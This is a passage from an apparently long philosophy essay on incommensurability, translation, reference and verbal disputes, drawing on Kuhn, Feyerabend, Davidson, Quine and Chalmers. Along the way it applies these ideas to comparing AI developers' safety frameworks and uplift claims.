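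Feyerabend points out that the word "down" has also changed its meaning. People once used it for a fixed direction in space. They argued that if the Earth were round, anyone on the far side would fall off, and some Greek thinkers looked for what kept the Earth itself from falling. In Newton's physics no direction in space is special, so "down" has to mean "towards a particular centre".

Two theories without a common measure can still contradict each other. Suppose somebody releases a stone ball just above the surface of the Moon. An Aristotelian believes that the natural place of a heavy body is the centre of the cosmos, where the Earth is, and so expects the ball to move away from the Moon. A Newtonian expects it to land there. Both might say "It will fall down" while expecting opposite things. But if a bystander asks whether the ball will touch the Moon, the Aristotelian has to answer no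 and the Newtonian yes.

To deny that these answers conflict, Feyerabend would have to hold that "ball" and "touch" also change their meanings. He did claim that all the descriptive terms of the old theory change meaning. But his detailed arguments concern words like "impetus", "temperature" and "down", whose older use relied on a law or a cosmology that the new theory rejects. He has no similar argument about "touch", and line 5 fails if even a few such words keep their meaning.

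### Kuhn's broad thesis and his narrow one

Kuhn's thesis was originally about much more than words. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" to mean the framework of concepts, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. He argued that supporters of competing paradigms differ in three respects, and Sankey quotes a passage for each.

- They disagree about which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution. "Their standards or their definitions of science are not the same." Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain why pieces of matter attract each other. Newton's theory did not explain it, and many of them rejected the theory for that reason. Once the theory was established, physicists stopped treating the question as a scientific one.
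- They use different concepts, even if they keep the old words. To move to Einstein's physics, people had to change what they meant by space, time, matter and force all together.
- They perceive different things. Where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, an Aristotelian sees a heavy body whose fall is held back. Kuhn wrote that the two groups "practice their trades in different worlds", and admitted that he could not explain this any further.

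These differences need not occur together. Two chemists could use every word in the same sense and still disagree about which problems matter. Over the next three decades, Kuhn gradually dropped standards and perception from his definition, leaving only concepts. By the time of *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he called two theories incommensurable if they could not both be fully translated into a common language.

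Kuhn also held that translation fails only for small clusters of terms. As a student, he had found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed absurd for such an able thinker. They made sense once he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered every kind of change, including growth and decay. He had to reinterpret only a few connected words and could understand the rest of the text as before.

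Kuhn uses "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's mechanics to explain why terms form clusters. Students learn these words mainly from examples and laws rather than definitions. Some take the second law as given, use it to measure mass, and then learn the law of gravity as a fact astronomers discovered. Others could start from the law of gravity and learn the second law from experiments. Both groups apply the words to the same things and agree on all the laws, so nobody notices that they learned the words differently.

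Suppose astronomers then find that the Moon's orbit does not fit the theory. Students from the first group can consider changing the law of gravity, but they treat the second law as part of what "mass" means. The second group does the reverse. If neither change works and both laws must be abandoned, the old vocabulary cannot express the result. Kuhn argues that some of the symbols in Einstein's equations no longer refer to the same things as in Newton's, even though the equations may look like corrected versions of Newton's. A translator therefore can't replace "mass" without also replacing "force".

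Commentators disagree about how much of the 1962 thesis Kuhn gave up. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start, and that the later version develops it rather than replacing it with something weaker. This reading is more plausible for what Kuhn wrote about concepts than for his remark about different worlds. Either way, the later thesis leaves most of the vocabulary shared. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, argues that two vocabularies must overlap in major ways, because otherwise nobody who spoke one could learn the other.

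### Planets and the no-overlap principle

The later thesis concerns kind terms, words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. According to Kuhn's no-overlap principle, two kind terms in the same vocabulary cannot apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. A dog can be an animal because all dogs are animals, but it cannot also be a cat. If people found a creature that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word.

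The word "planet" breaks the principle when someone tries to combine Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets travel around the Earth, with Copernicus's, in which they travel around the sun.

| Body | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | Not a planet |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both count Mars as a planet, but Ptolemy also counts the sun, while Copernicus counts the earth instead. Neither kind includes the other, so a Ptolemaic astronomer cannot add Copernicus's kind to the vocabulary and leave the rest unchanged. The astronomer also cannot translate "Planets travel around the sun" by repeating it, because with Ptolemy's meaning of "planet" the sentence implies that the sun travels around itself.

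A new word, "planet-C", for the bodies on Copernicus's list would only partly solve this problem. It would apply to the right things, but people also use a kind term to form expectations, because they believe that certain laws hold for everything of that kind. An astronomer who accepted both kinds would expect Mars to travel around the Earth, as one of Ptolemy's planets, and around the sun, as one of Copernicus's. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn allows people to add the foreign terms, provided they keep them apart from their own and everyone knows which set is in use. A historian can therefore label words by their source to report what Copernicus claimed, but nobody can reason with both kinds at once as if they belonged to one classification.

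An example Kuhn takes from the linguist John Lyons helps explain the failure. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but none of them matches the English "mat". Whenever "The cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the situation correctly, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. An English speaker and a French speaker can therefore agree or disagree about where any particular cat sat, even though the English sentence has no exact French equivalent.

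Feyerabend did not count Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories as incommensurable, because planetary astronomy is not comprehensive enough. Even if they are incommensurable in Kuhn's sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that astronomers can directly compare their predictions of where a planet will appear in the sky. If the two theories put Mars in different places tonight, at least one of them is wrong, even if they mean different things by "planet".

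### Shared values and different weights

The part of Kuhn's 1962 thesis about standards survives as methodological incommensurability. In Kuhn's later version, scientists agree about what makes a theory good, and he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But no rule sets how much each value should count, and scientists may also disagree about how to apply a value, for example about which of two theories is simpler.

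Suppose two scientists score two theories out of 10. They agree that theory X deserves 8 for accuracy and 4 for scope, and that theory Y deserves 5 for accuracy and 8 for scope.

| Weights | Theory X | Theory Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy, 30% scope | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% accuracy, 70% scope | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The first scientist prefers X and the second prefers Y, even though they agree on all the scores. Real theories don't have scores, and Kuhn denied that any such procedure could settle the choice for everyone. In 1949, Albert Einstein had similarly described judging the premises of a theory as a "reciprocal weighing of incommensurable qualities".

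The two scientists can use all their words in the same sense and still contradict each other, so their disagreement is not a problem of translation. Similarly, two assessors of an AI model could agree on every test result but disagree about whether to release it, because one gives more weight to rare catastrophes and the other to frequent small harms. Kuhn saw such disagreements as rational and wanted an account of science that allowed for them.

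### Comparison without translation

Many readers took Kuhn and Feyerabend to mean that incommensurable theories cannot be compared. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, attributed to both the view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Both repeatedly rejected this reading. Feyerabend had partly invited it by writing that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise", but earlier in the same paper he had described an experiment that decided between two such theories.

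The experiment concerned Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Classical thermodynamics describes heat without assuming anything about what it consists of. Its second law implies that no machine can run forever by taking heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning all of it into work. A Brownian particle is such a machine, because it takes heat from the fluid and turns it into the work of pushing through the fluid. To prove this directly, physicists would have had to follow the particle's exact path while measuring minute changes in the heat around it, and no instrument could do that. People had long known about the jittering, but nobody could have discovered from thermodynamics alone that it refuted the second law.

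The kinetic theory provided an indirect route. If heat is molecular motion, molecules must keep hitting the particle. Einstein calculated the statistical pattern this should produce, in which a particle typically drifts twice as far in four times the time. The physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions. Physicists then had a successful explanation of the jittering which implied that the second law has exceptions.

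Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable rivals to a successful theory, because some facts count against a theory only when a rival explains them. The history supports this conclusion, but it gives less support to the idea that the theories were compared without a shared vocabulary. Perrin could report distances under a microscope and times on a clock, and a supporter of classical thermodynamics had no reason to understand "distance" or "time" differently, even though "heat", "temperature" and "entropy" were in dispute.

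Feyerabend acknowledged that his claim about comparable consequences raised a problem for crucial experiments, and he credited the philosopher Herbert Feigl with pointing this out. Feyerabend's solution was to compare behaviour. A robot without sense organs could have a theory built into it, along with information about the starting conditions. If it reacts to its surroundings just as trained observers do, the theory predicts successfully. One could test two theories this way without asking whether any sentence of one means the same as a sentence of the other. Feyerabend admitted that the test has a subjective element, because the observers are the standard and their own theories influence what they perceive and do.

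Kuhn thought a person could understand two incommensurable theories by becoming bilingual, learning each vocabulary as a child learns a language, without translating one into the other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he argued that historians can and must interpret an old theory for modern readers, but that they cannot translate it and do not need to. Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could understand a concept they could not translate. On Kuhn's account, bilinguals must always remember which community they are speaking to. Feyerabend similarly allowed a person to use incommensurable concepts on different occasions, but never in the same argument.

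A bilingual astronomer could calculate the position of Mars from Ptolemy's theory and again from Copernicus's, then look at the sky to see which result was closer. The astronomer uses "planet" in two senses but never has to equate them. For Kuhn, evaluation always compares two bodies of belief, while the beliefs that both sides share stay fixed. He judges the two by how well they solve puzzles.

This works where the two vocabularies agree. Kuhn warns that where they differ, the same words can make different statements, so strong evidence for one statement may not be evidence for the other. Someone who knows both vocabularies can explain to each side why they are talking past each other, but cannot decide between them using a sentence that only one side can state.

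### Trading zones

Most people who work across such a divide are not bilingual. The historian of physics Peter Galison, in *Image and Logic* (1997), described how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers cooperate without fully learning one another's languages. He called the places where they do so trading zones, after anthropologists' studies of trade between peoples who attach different meanings to the goods they exchange. The groups develop a jargon, like the pidgins that traders speak, that covers only what they need to coordinate. One of his cases is physicists and engineers working on radar during the Second World War. Such a jargon can grow into a full language in which newcomers to a field are trained.

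Suppose a theorist and an instrument maker agree to say a detector "fired" whenever its counter goes up by one. The theorist takes this to mean that a particle passed through, while the instrument maker takes it to mean that the current exceeded a set value. They can still work together for years. If one says the detector fired 40 times last night and the other says 50, they contradict each other, and they can settle the disagreement by reading the counter.

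Trading zones therefore show that people can coordinate, and can contradict each other on particular points, without translating their whole theories. This is compatible with Kuhn's view that no common language can express everything in two scientific specialties, since a jargon expresses only a small part. But the theorist and the instrument maker cannot tell from a count of 40 alone whether there were 40 particles. Each needs a bridge principle to get from the count to a disputed claim, and they may not accept the same one. Agreement in the jargon can also hide the different conclusions that the two sides draw from it.

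### A checklist

Each kind of incommensurability has its own conditions. Developer A's damage levels and developer B's "High" category for automated intrusion, both from the invented dispute, are a useful test case for these conditions.

Two vocabularies are incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense if they meet all of these conditions:

- They belong to comprehensive theories, which their supporters understand as descriptions of reality and not just as tools for prediction.
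- The principles of each theory fix the meanings of its main terms, including those in reports of observations.
- Anyone who uses the main terms of one theory relies on principles that the other theory rules out.
- Neither theory can define the other's main terms, and no bridge between them is acceptable to both sides.

A and B fail the first two, since safety frameworks are not comprehensive theories and leave ordinary words like "network" with their usual meanings.

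For Kuhn's later sense, with the kind of mismatch that "planet" illustrates, the conditions are:

- The vocabularies contain clusters of kind terms that people have to learn together.
- A kind in one vocabulary shares some members with a kind in the other, but neither includes the other.
- People expect the members of each kind to follow certain laws, and the two sets of laws lead to conflicting expectations about the shared members.

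A's "below level 2" and B's "High" may well overlap in this way, since model M can belong to both, but overlap alone does not create the difficulty. A could copy B's definition of "High" into its own framework and apply both terms to M without forming contradictory expectations about it. The difficulty would arise only if the companies treated their categories as natural kinds of model, each with its own laws of behaviour.

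Methodological incommensurability requires no difference in meaning:

- Both sides accept roughly the same values.
- They have no agreed rule for applying and weighing them.
- Some reasonable weighting favours each side's conclusion.

A and B could easily meet these conditions. They might agree on what M can do, how much damage it is likely to add and how useful it is to network defenders, and still disagree about whether to release it.

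## Objections from translation and reference

Kuhn and Feyerabend held that incommensurable theories are rivals, that historians can explain an old theory to modern readers, and that experiments can favour one theory over another. Their critics thought that none of this could be true if the theories were incommensurable.

### Rivals without shared meanings

Shapere's question, whether such theories would be rivals at all, rests on a short argument:

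1. Two theories are rivals only if one makes a claim that the other rules out.
2. A theory can rule out a claim only if its vocabulary can express that claim.
3. If the theories share no meanings, neither can express any claim of the other.
4. So they are not rivals.

On this reasoning, a physicist could accept both Newton's mechanics and the impetus theory, just as one can accept both a theory of earthquakes and a theory of inflation.

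Feyerabend answered that the theories disagree about what exists, which amounts to denying line 2. In a 1965 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the new theory gives the old theory's concepts "zero extension", meaning that nothing falls under them.

But on Feyerabend's own account, the vocabulary of Newton's mechanics cannot define "impetus". A Newtonian can still state the disagreement by talking about the word, and say "The word 'impetus', as medieval physicists used it, applies to nothing." This contradicts the medieval physicist's view that the word applies to something in every thrown stone. Both sides use the name of the word and the phrase "applies to", which belong to neither theory of motion. The theories are rivals, as Feyerabend said, but stating their rivalry requires shared terms from a wider language.

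A sentence about an empty concept can still be true. In first-order logic, "every impetus fades" is true if there are no impetuses, so only claims that require an impetus to exist conflict with Newton's theory. Similarly, a developer's claim to have safeguards for every model at its top danger level is true if no model is at that level.

### Describing the untranslatable

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson thought that historians of incommensurable theories refute themselves. Putnam wrote in 1981 that it is "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, remarked that "Kuhn is brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", but that he says it in the language we use after it. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, reconstructs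 the argument roughly as follows:

1. A historian claims that certain old terms have no translation into our language.
2. To prove this, the historian explains in our language what the terms mean.
3. To explain in our language what a term means is to translate it into our language.
4. So if the proof succeeds, the claim is false.

Sankey accepts the reasoning but thinks it applies only to the claim that translation into English as a whole fails. Kuhn and Feyerabend were comparing the technical vocabularies of two theories, and English contains both. Feyerabend explains in English what "impetus" meant, but argues that nobody can define it using the principles of Newton's mechanics. Kuhn made the same reply in 1983, citing his view that translation fails only for small clusters of terms.

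Davidson mainly argued against a more extreme idea, that there could be a language with no significant part we could translate. He accepted that translation can fail locally, and he thought we can understand these failures because translation succeeds around them. The later Kuhn's view is close to his on this point.

Davidson argues that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. Without translation, we would need some other reason to call something a language, and he examines two possibilities.

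- The language might organise the world in its own way. But organising means arranging several things. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an instruction to organise the closet itself, and not the things in it, would be baffling. To see that a language sorts things differently, we must already be able to pick out the things it sorts, and Davidson thinks we can then translate much of it.
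- The language might fit all possible evidence. Davidson thinks this adds nothing to saying that its sentences are largely true. He then turns to a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. For every sentence of a language, the theory must imply a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the sentence. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth independently of translation, so "largely true but not translatable" is no help.

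Sankey objects that Davidson confuses what makes something a language with how we could tell that it is one. He also thinks we can tell that something is a language without translating it. Travellers recognise the local speech as language without understanding it, and people can recognise a code before anyone breaks it. The issue hardly arises for scientists, because rival theorists usually share a natural language and nobody doubts that the other side is speaking one.

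### Understanding without translating

Putnam also assumed that we can understand a foreign term only by translating it. Kuhn replied with his account of bilinguals, which has good support, since children learn their first language without having another to translate it into. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, adds that translation relates two languages, whereas understanding relates a person to a language. People may therefore understand something that their vocabulary cannot express.

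One objection is that any natural language can express any thought a person can have, so anyone who understands a term could translate it. Sankey concedes this for natural languages, because they can borrow words without limit, but calls the concession trivial. English can always borrow the word "impetus" from medieval Latin and then translate "impetus" as "impetus". A restricted technical vocabulary cannot borrow without limit. If developer A copies developer B's definition of "High" into its own framework, the enlarged framework can express B's claim, but this does not show that A's original terms could.

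### A ketch or a yawl

Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more directly relevant to contradiction. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he had a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses "yawl" a little differently and has made no mistake about the boat.

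If you answer "That isn't a yawl", you contradict him if he has mistaken the boat for a yawl, but not if he uses the word differently from you. Davidson argues that we have to work out what people mean and what they believe together, from the sentences they accept. We can begin only by assuming that they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Some disagreement will remain, and no general principle or evidence can force us to count it as a difference in belief rather than in concepts. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts are radically different from ours. He adds that we cannot intelligibly say that everyone shares one conceptual scheme either.

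Sankey accepts charity towards people but not towards theories, because many theories in the history of science were profoundly mistaken. A chemist who believed in phlogiston was still right about tables, weather and the price of mercury, and those shared beliefs are enough for interpretation. The distinction also matters for safety claims, because a reader who always chose the interpretation that made a developer's claim true would never catch a false one.

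Davidson's argument is therefore strong against the idea of a language that nobody could interpret. But it does little to weaken Kuhn's later thesis, which requires only that two technical vocabularies lack translations for some of each other's terms.

### The same thing under two names

In *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that theories can conflict even when their terms differ in meaning. He relied on the distinction between a term's sense, roughly the way it describes something, and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer claims that the morning star has a moon and another claims that the evening star has none, at most one of them is right, even if neither knows they are talking about the same planet.

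The bridge principle here is "the morning star is the evening star". If it is true, the two claims cannot both be true, whether or not either astronomer accepts it. Acceptance matters when we want to show an astronomer that he has to give something up.

Scheffler's argument works wherever reference stays the same, but reference can change along with sense. For example, "planet" included the sun for Ptolemy but not for Copernicus. Other terms, such as "phlogiston", turn out to refer to nothing. From the 1970s, many of Scheffler's successors relied on the causal theory of reference. In this theory, someone introduces a term in the presence of a sample, and later speakers inherit its reference through a chain of use. Their beliefs about the thing can change completely without changing what the term refers to.

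Sankey lists three difficulties for this theory. Pointing at a jar of gas does not settle whether the new word means oxygen, gases in general or anything transparent, so the speaker also needs a description. The theory must also allow for words like "phlogiston" that refer to nothing, and for later use to change what a word refers to. Recent accounts combine causes with descriptions. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao proposes descriptions of causes that include the experimental conditions. A description such as "the gas that comes off heated calx of mercury and makes a candle flare" could still identify the gas after chemical theory changes.

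Sankey thinks such accounts leave little room for theories to differ radically in what their terms refer to. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* similarly argues that the reference of these terms can change, but that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory involves a change of reference.

### Priestley's air

The chemist Joseph Priestley provides a harder case. He heated calx of mercury, now called mercury oxide, and collected the gas that came off, which modern chemists call oxygen. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in the gas, charcoal glowed brighter, and mice stayed conscious longer than in ordinary air. Priestley believed that burning bodies give off phlogiston and that this gas could absorb more of it than ordinary air, so he named it "dephlogisticated air".

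Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" has a false theory built into it, because there is no phlogiston to remove. If the term refers to oxygen anyway, the false theory seems to make no difference. If it refers to nothing, Priestley's reports of his experiments were not about anything. Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that the reference varies from one use to another. When Priestley says that a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air, he is talking about the gas in the vessel, so he refers to oxygen and is right. He refers to nothing when he uses the phrase to mean whatever is left after phlogiston is removed from air.

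On Kitcher's account, a critic of Priestley can contradict him about the mouse without accepting any of his theory. The practice of chemists at the time fits this well. According to *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements*, some used "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with other names for oxygen, even names from a rival theory. But the word "dephlogisticated" on its own had no counterpart in the theory without phlogiston, so a phrase can have an equivalent even if one of its parts has none.

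The weakness of this view is that the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Priestley usually had both the gas and the theory in mind, and nothing he wrote separates them neatly. An interpreter might be tempted to read him as referring to oxygen only when that makes him right, and would then never find him wrong about oxygen.

### Newtonian mass and the every-reading rule

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference (1973)*, considered a term with two candidates for its reference and nothing to decide between them. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same at every speed. In relativity, two quantities resemble Newton's mass. Rest mass, m, is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass, M, grows with speed:

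M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity. Relativistic mass therefore satisfies only the first Newtonian belief, and rest mass only the second. At everyday speeds the two masses are almost exactly equal, so Newton could not tell from his measurements which one he was measuring.

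On Field's view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the Newtonian word "mass" partially refers to both relativistic mass and rest mass, and there is no fact about which one it referred to. Modern preferences about terminology don't settle what Newtonians meant. In a 1948 letter quoted in Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein advised physicists to use only rest mass, but this was advice about how to write physics.

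A Newtonian claim can still be definitely false. "A body's mass falls as it speeds up" is false of rest mass, which stays the same, and false of relativistic mass, which rises. "A body's mass stays the same as it speeds up" is true of the first and false of the second. This suggests a rule for any claim that contains an unclear term:

- If the claim is true on every admissible reading of the term, count it as true.
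- If it is false on every admissible reading, count it as refuted.
- If the readings split, count it as undecided until somebody specifies the reading.

The rule is useful for safety claims. Suppose a developer reports its chatbot's uplift for novices attempting a laboratory procedure without stating the baseline. With the chatbot, 25 in 100 novices succeed. Among comparable novices, 20 in 100 succeed with last year's chatbot, 10 with a search engine and 5 with a textbook. The uplift is 5, 15 or 20 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

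| Claim | Last year's chatbot | Search engine | Textbook | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift is below 3 points | False | False | False | Refuted |
| Uplift is below 10 points | True | False | False | Undecided |
| Uplift is below 25 points | True | True | True | True |
| The chatbot more than doubles the success rate | False | True | True | Undecided |

More experiments of the same kind would not settle the undecided claims, because every number is already known. Only a choice of baseline would.

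Two undecided claims can also be refuted together. If the developer writes both that the uplift is below 10 points and that the chatbot more than doubles the success rate, no single baseline makes both true. The Newtonian beliefs about momentum and constant mass fail together in the same way. This reasoning assumes that the unclear term has the same meaning throughout, which is fair for one document. But two developers may well have different baselines in mind, so one could say that the uplift is below 10 points and the other that it is above 10, and both could be right.

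The verdicts also depend on which readings are admissible. Adding a far-fetched reading can turn a refuted claim into an undecided one, and dropping an awkward reading can do the reverse. An assessor should list the admissible readings from the author's definitions and usage before working out the verdicts. If a developer states its baseline, there is only one reading. Many unclear terms will cause no trouble. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, because nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to them, but that this does not normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. Physicists could disagree about whether an electron's charge, its mass or both belong to the definition of "electron" and still apply the word to the same particles.

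### Quine's many manuals

Quine's doubts about translation go further than his example of swapped words. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working out an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" also fits, because every rabbit has parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after translating "the same". If the linguist translates that phrase differently to suit each translation of "gavagai", both can fit the speaker's answer.

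Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers say or would say and still be incompatible with one another. He also held that there is nothing to meaning beyond such behaviour, so no hidden fact makes one manual correct.

*Incommensurability and the indeterminacy of translation* (Sankey 1991) contrasts Quine's thesis with Kuhn's view. For Kuhn, incommensurable theories have no fully adequate translation, whereas Quine's thesis is "not that there is no acceptable translation, but that there are many". Kuhn also needs facts about meaning that go beyond behaviour, because without them he could not say that a translation that fits all the behaviour still loses something. His view does allow a weaker indeterminacy, since a translator with no exact translation may have to choose between two equally inexact ones.

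Even if Quine is right, his rabbit example gives no reason to doubt that there can be a fact about whether two claims in different languages conflict. Suppose a foreign speaker reports exactly one gavagai in a field, and an English speaker reports exactly two rabbits. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", the reports conflict. If it means "rabbit part", a word-for-word translation has the foreign speaker counting a single rabbit part, but every rabbit has many. To fit the evidence, a translation manual that uses "rabbit part" must also translate the counting phrase differently, perhaps as "the rabbit parts here all belong to one rabbit". The reports then conflict again, so the two speakers can't both be right under either translation, even though the translations differ on what "gavagai" refers to.

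Quine also thought that two translation manuals could differ about what whole sentences mean, translating the same foreign sentence into incompatible English claims. There might then be no fact about whether the foreign sentence contradicts a given English one. Convincing examples are hard to find, because the differences would have to spread through the whole language. Such differences are also more likely in abstract theory than in remarks about a rabbit in plain view.

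The every-reading rule applies here if we treat each acceptable translation manual as a reading. Two claims conflict if they conflict on every manual, and likewise for compatibility. Indeterminacy therefore leaves the question open only where the manuals disagree, and on Quine's view no further fact settles whether the claims conflict in those cases.

Quine thought that the same doubts arise between speakers of one language, so they would apply to A and B even though both write in English. But an assessor who is unsure whether A's "damage" includes the cost of repairing a network can ask A. The answer rules out every reading on which A would have answered differently. If several readings remain, A's claim may still conflict with B's on all of them or on none.

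## Disputes about words and disputes about facts

An assessor can ask a developer what it means by a word, but people often confidently use words they cannot define. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a way to tell whether a disagreement is only about a word, even if nobody can define that word.

### Taking the word away

Chalmers starts from a story by the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree about every movement can still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

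His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Forbid the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that would settle the original dispute if they came to agree on it.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute is probably verbal.

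For example, two assessors might disagree about whether a chatbot is "dangerous". When they restate their claims without that word, one predicts that the chatbot will increase fraud next year and the other predicts that it won't, so they disagree about a fact. If they instead agree about fraud and everything else the chatbot will do, they may have nothing left to argue about.

The sentence in step 2 must not be about how to use the forbidden word. Astronomers who agree on Pluto's size and orbit might still disagree about whether science should respect tradition. Resolving that disagreement could settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by deciding what to call a planet, so Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, the parties can forbid that word too.

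When each side can define the disputed word, Chalmers gives each definition its own subscript. In a debate about free will, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The parties then look for a disagreement about freedom₁ or freedom₂, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they find none, they were arguing about the word "freedom".

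Two claims can contradict each other even if the dispute is verbal. Two employees of one developer might argue about whether a model is "Critical". Both intend the word as their company's framework defines it, but one misremembers the definition. Exactly one is right, yet they may agree about everything the model can do. They could settle the argument by reading the definition, without testing the model further.

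### Where the method fails

Sometimes people can't state a disagreement because they have run out of words for it. If a language's only moral word were "good", forbidding it would stop people from expressing their moral disputes but wouldn't resolve them. Chalmers thinks that even in English, a few words express concepts so basic that nothing simpler can replace them. His candidates include "ought", "conscious" and "exist". He calls disputes over such concepts bedrock disputes. For example, two people might agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

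Few words express basic concepts. "Car" does not, because if two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word. Chalmers admits that he cannot conclusively refute someone who thinks no concept is more basic than any other. On that view, the method still works but has no natural stopping point.

In safety disputes, the bedrock word is most likely to be "ought". Assessors who agree about a model's effects may still disagree about whether to release it, and they may be unable to state that disagreement without "ought", "acceptable" or some other moral term. This doesn't make it a dispute about words.

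Many disputes are partly about words. Suppose one assessor estimates that a model adds 3 billion dollars of damage a year, and another estimates 1 billion. The first includes the cost of repairing networks, which both put at 1.2 billion, and the second leaves it out. With repairs excluded, the estimates are 1.8 billion and 1 billion. So 1.2 billion of the 2 billion gap comes from their different definitions of "damage", and the assessors still disagree about the other 0.8 billion.

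Agreement can be merely verbal too. Two developers may both deny that their models provide "significant uplift" while using such different standards that each would reject the other's claim if it were spelled out. The method can expose this, but step 2 requires the parties to judge whether any remaining disagreement is itself about words, so they must already be able to recognise clear cases.

### Words that trigger duties

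Chalmers grants that some disputes about words are important. For example, a court often has to settle what the words of a law or contract mean to decide whether someone has broken it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) go further in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, arguing that people who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree when they use it.

In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree on how it tastes, but each has a different cutoff for "spicy", so each statement is true in the sense its speaker intends. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so Oscar and Callie are each recommending a cutoff by using the word as they do, and they cannot adopt both. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic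 negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to settle how it ought to be used.

This requires that people can disagree without their sentences contradicting each other, which also happens in simpler cases. If one student says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom" and another answers "No, there are two", they disagree. But according to a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The students disagree because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one proton. Similarly, Oscar conveys that they should call the chili spicy and Callie conveys that they should not, and these recommendations conflict.

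The United Nations definition of "torture" covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department formerly required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting loss of a significant bodily function. Two officials using these different definitions could agree about what waterboarding does to a prisoner but disagree about whether it is torture. Using a separate term for each definition would show that they mean different things, but they would still have to decide which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

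Two assessors applying a safety framework may agree on the size of a chatbot's uplift and disagree only about whether to call it "significant". If significant uplift is the framework's threshold for requiring safeguards, their choice of word determines whether the developer must add them. The assessors should then argue about the safeguards directly.

The main objection to Plunkett and Sundell is that speakers often reject this account of what they are doing. Somebody who says that waterboarding is torture will usually insist that they are talking about waterboarding, not the word "torture". Plunkett and Sundell concede in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) that many speakers would resist the idea that their debate is about language. They had already replied in 2013 that ordinary speakers are often wrong about how language works, and probably have no intuitions about such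 a fine distinction. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, they add that speakers often care more about other issues than about the word, and say this is compatible with their view.

*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that metalinguistic negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume, because their view implies that speakers don't know what they are saying and doesn't adequately explain why they don't. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that a metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dispute about values to be genuine.

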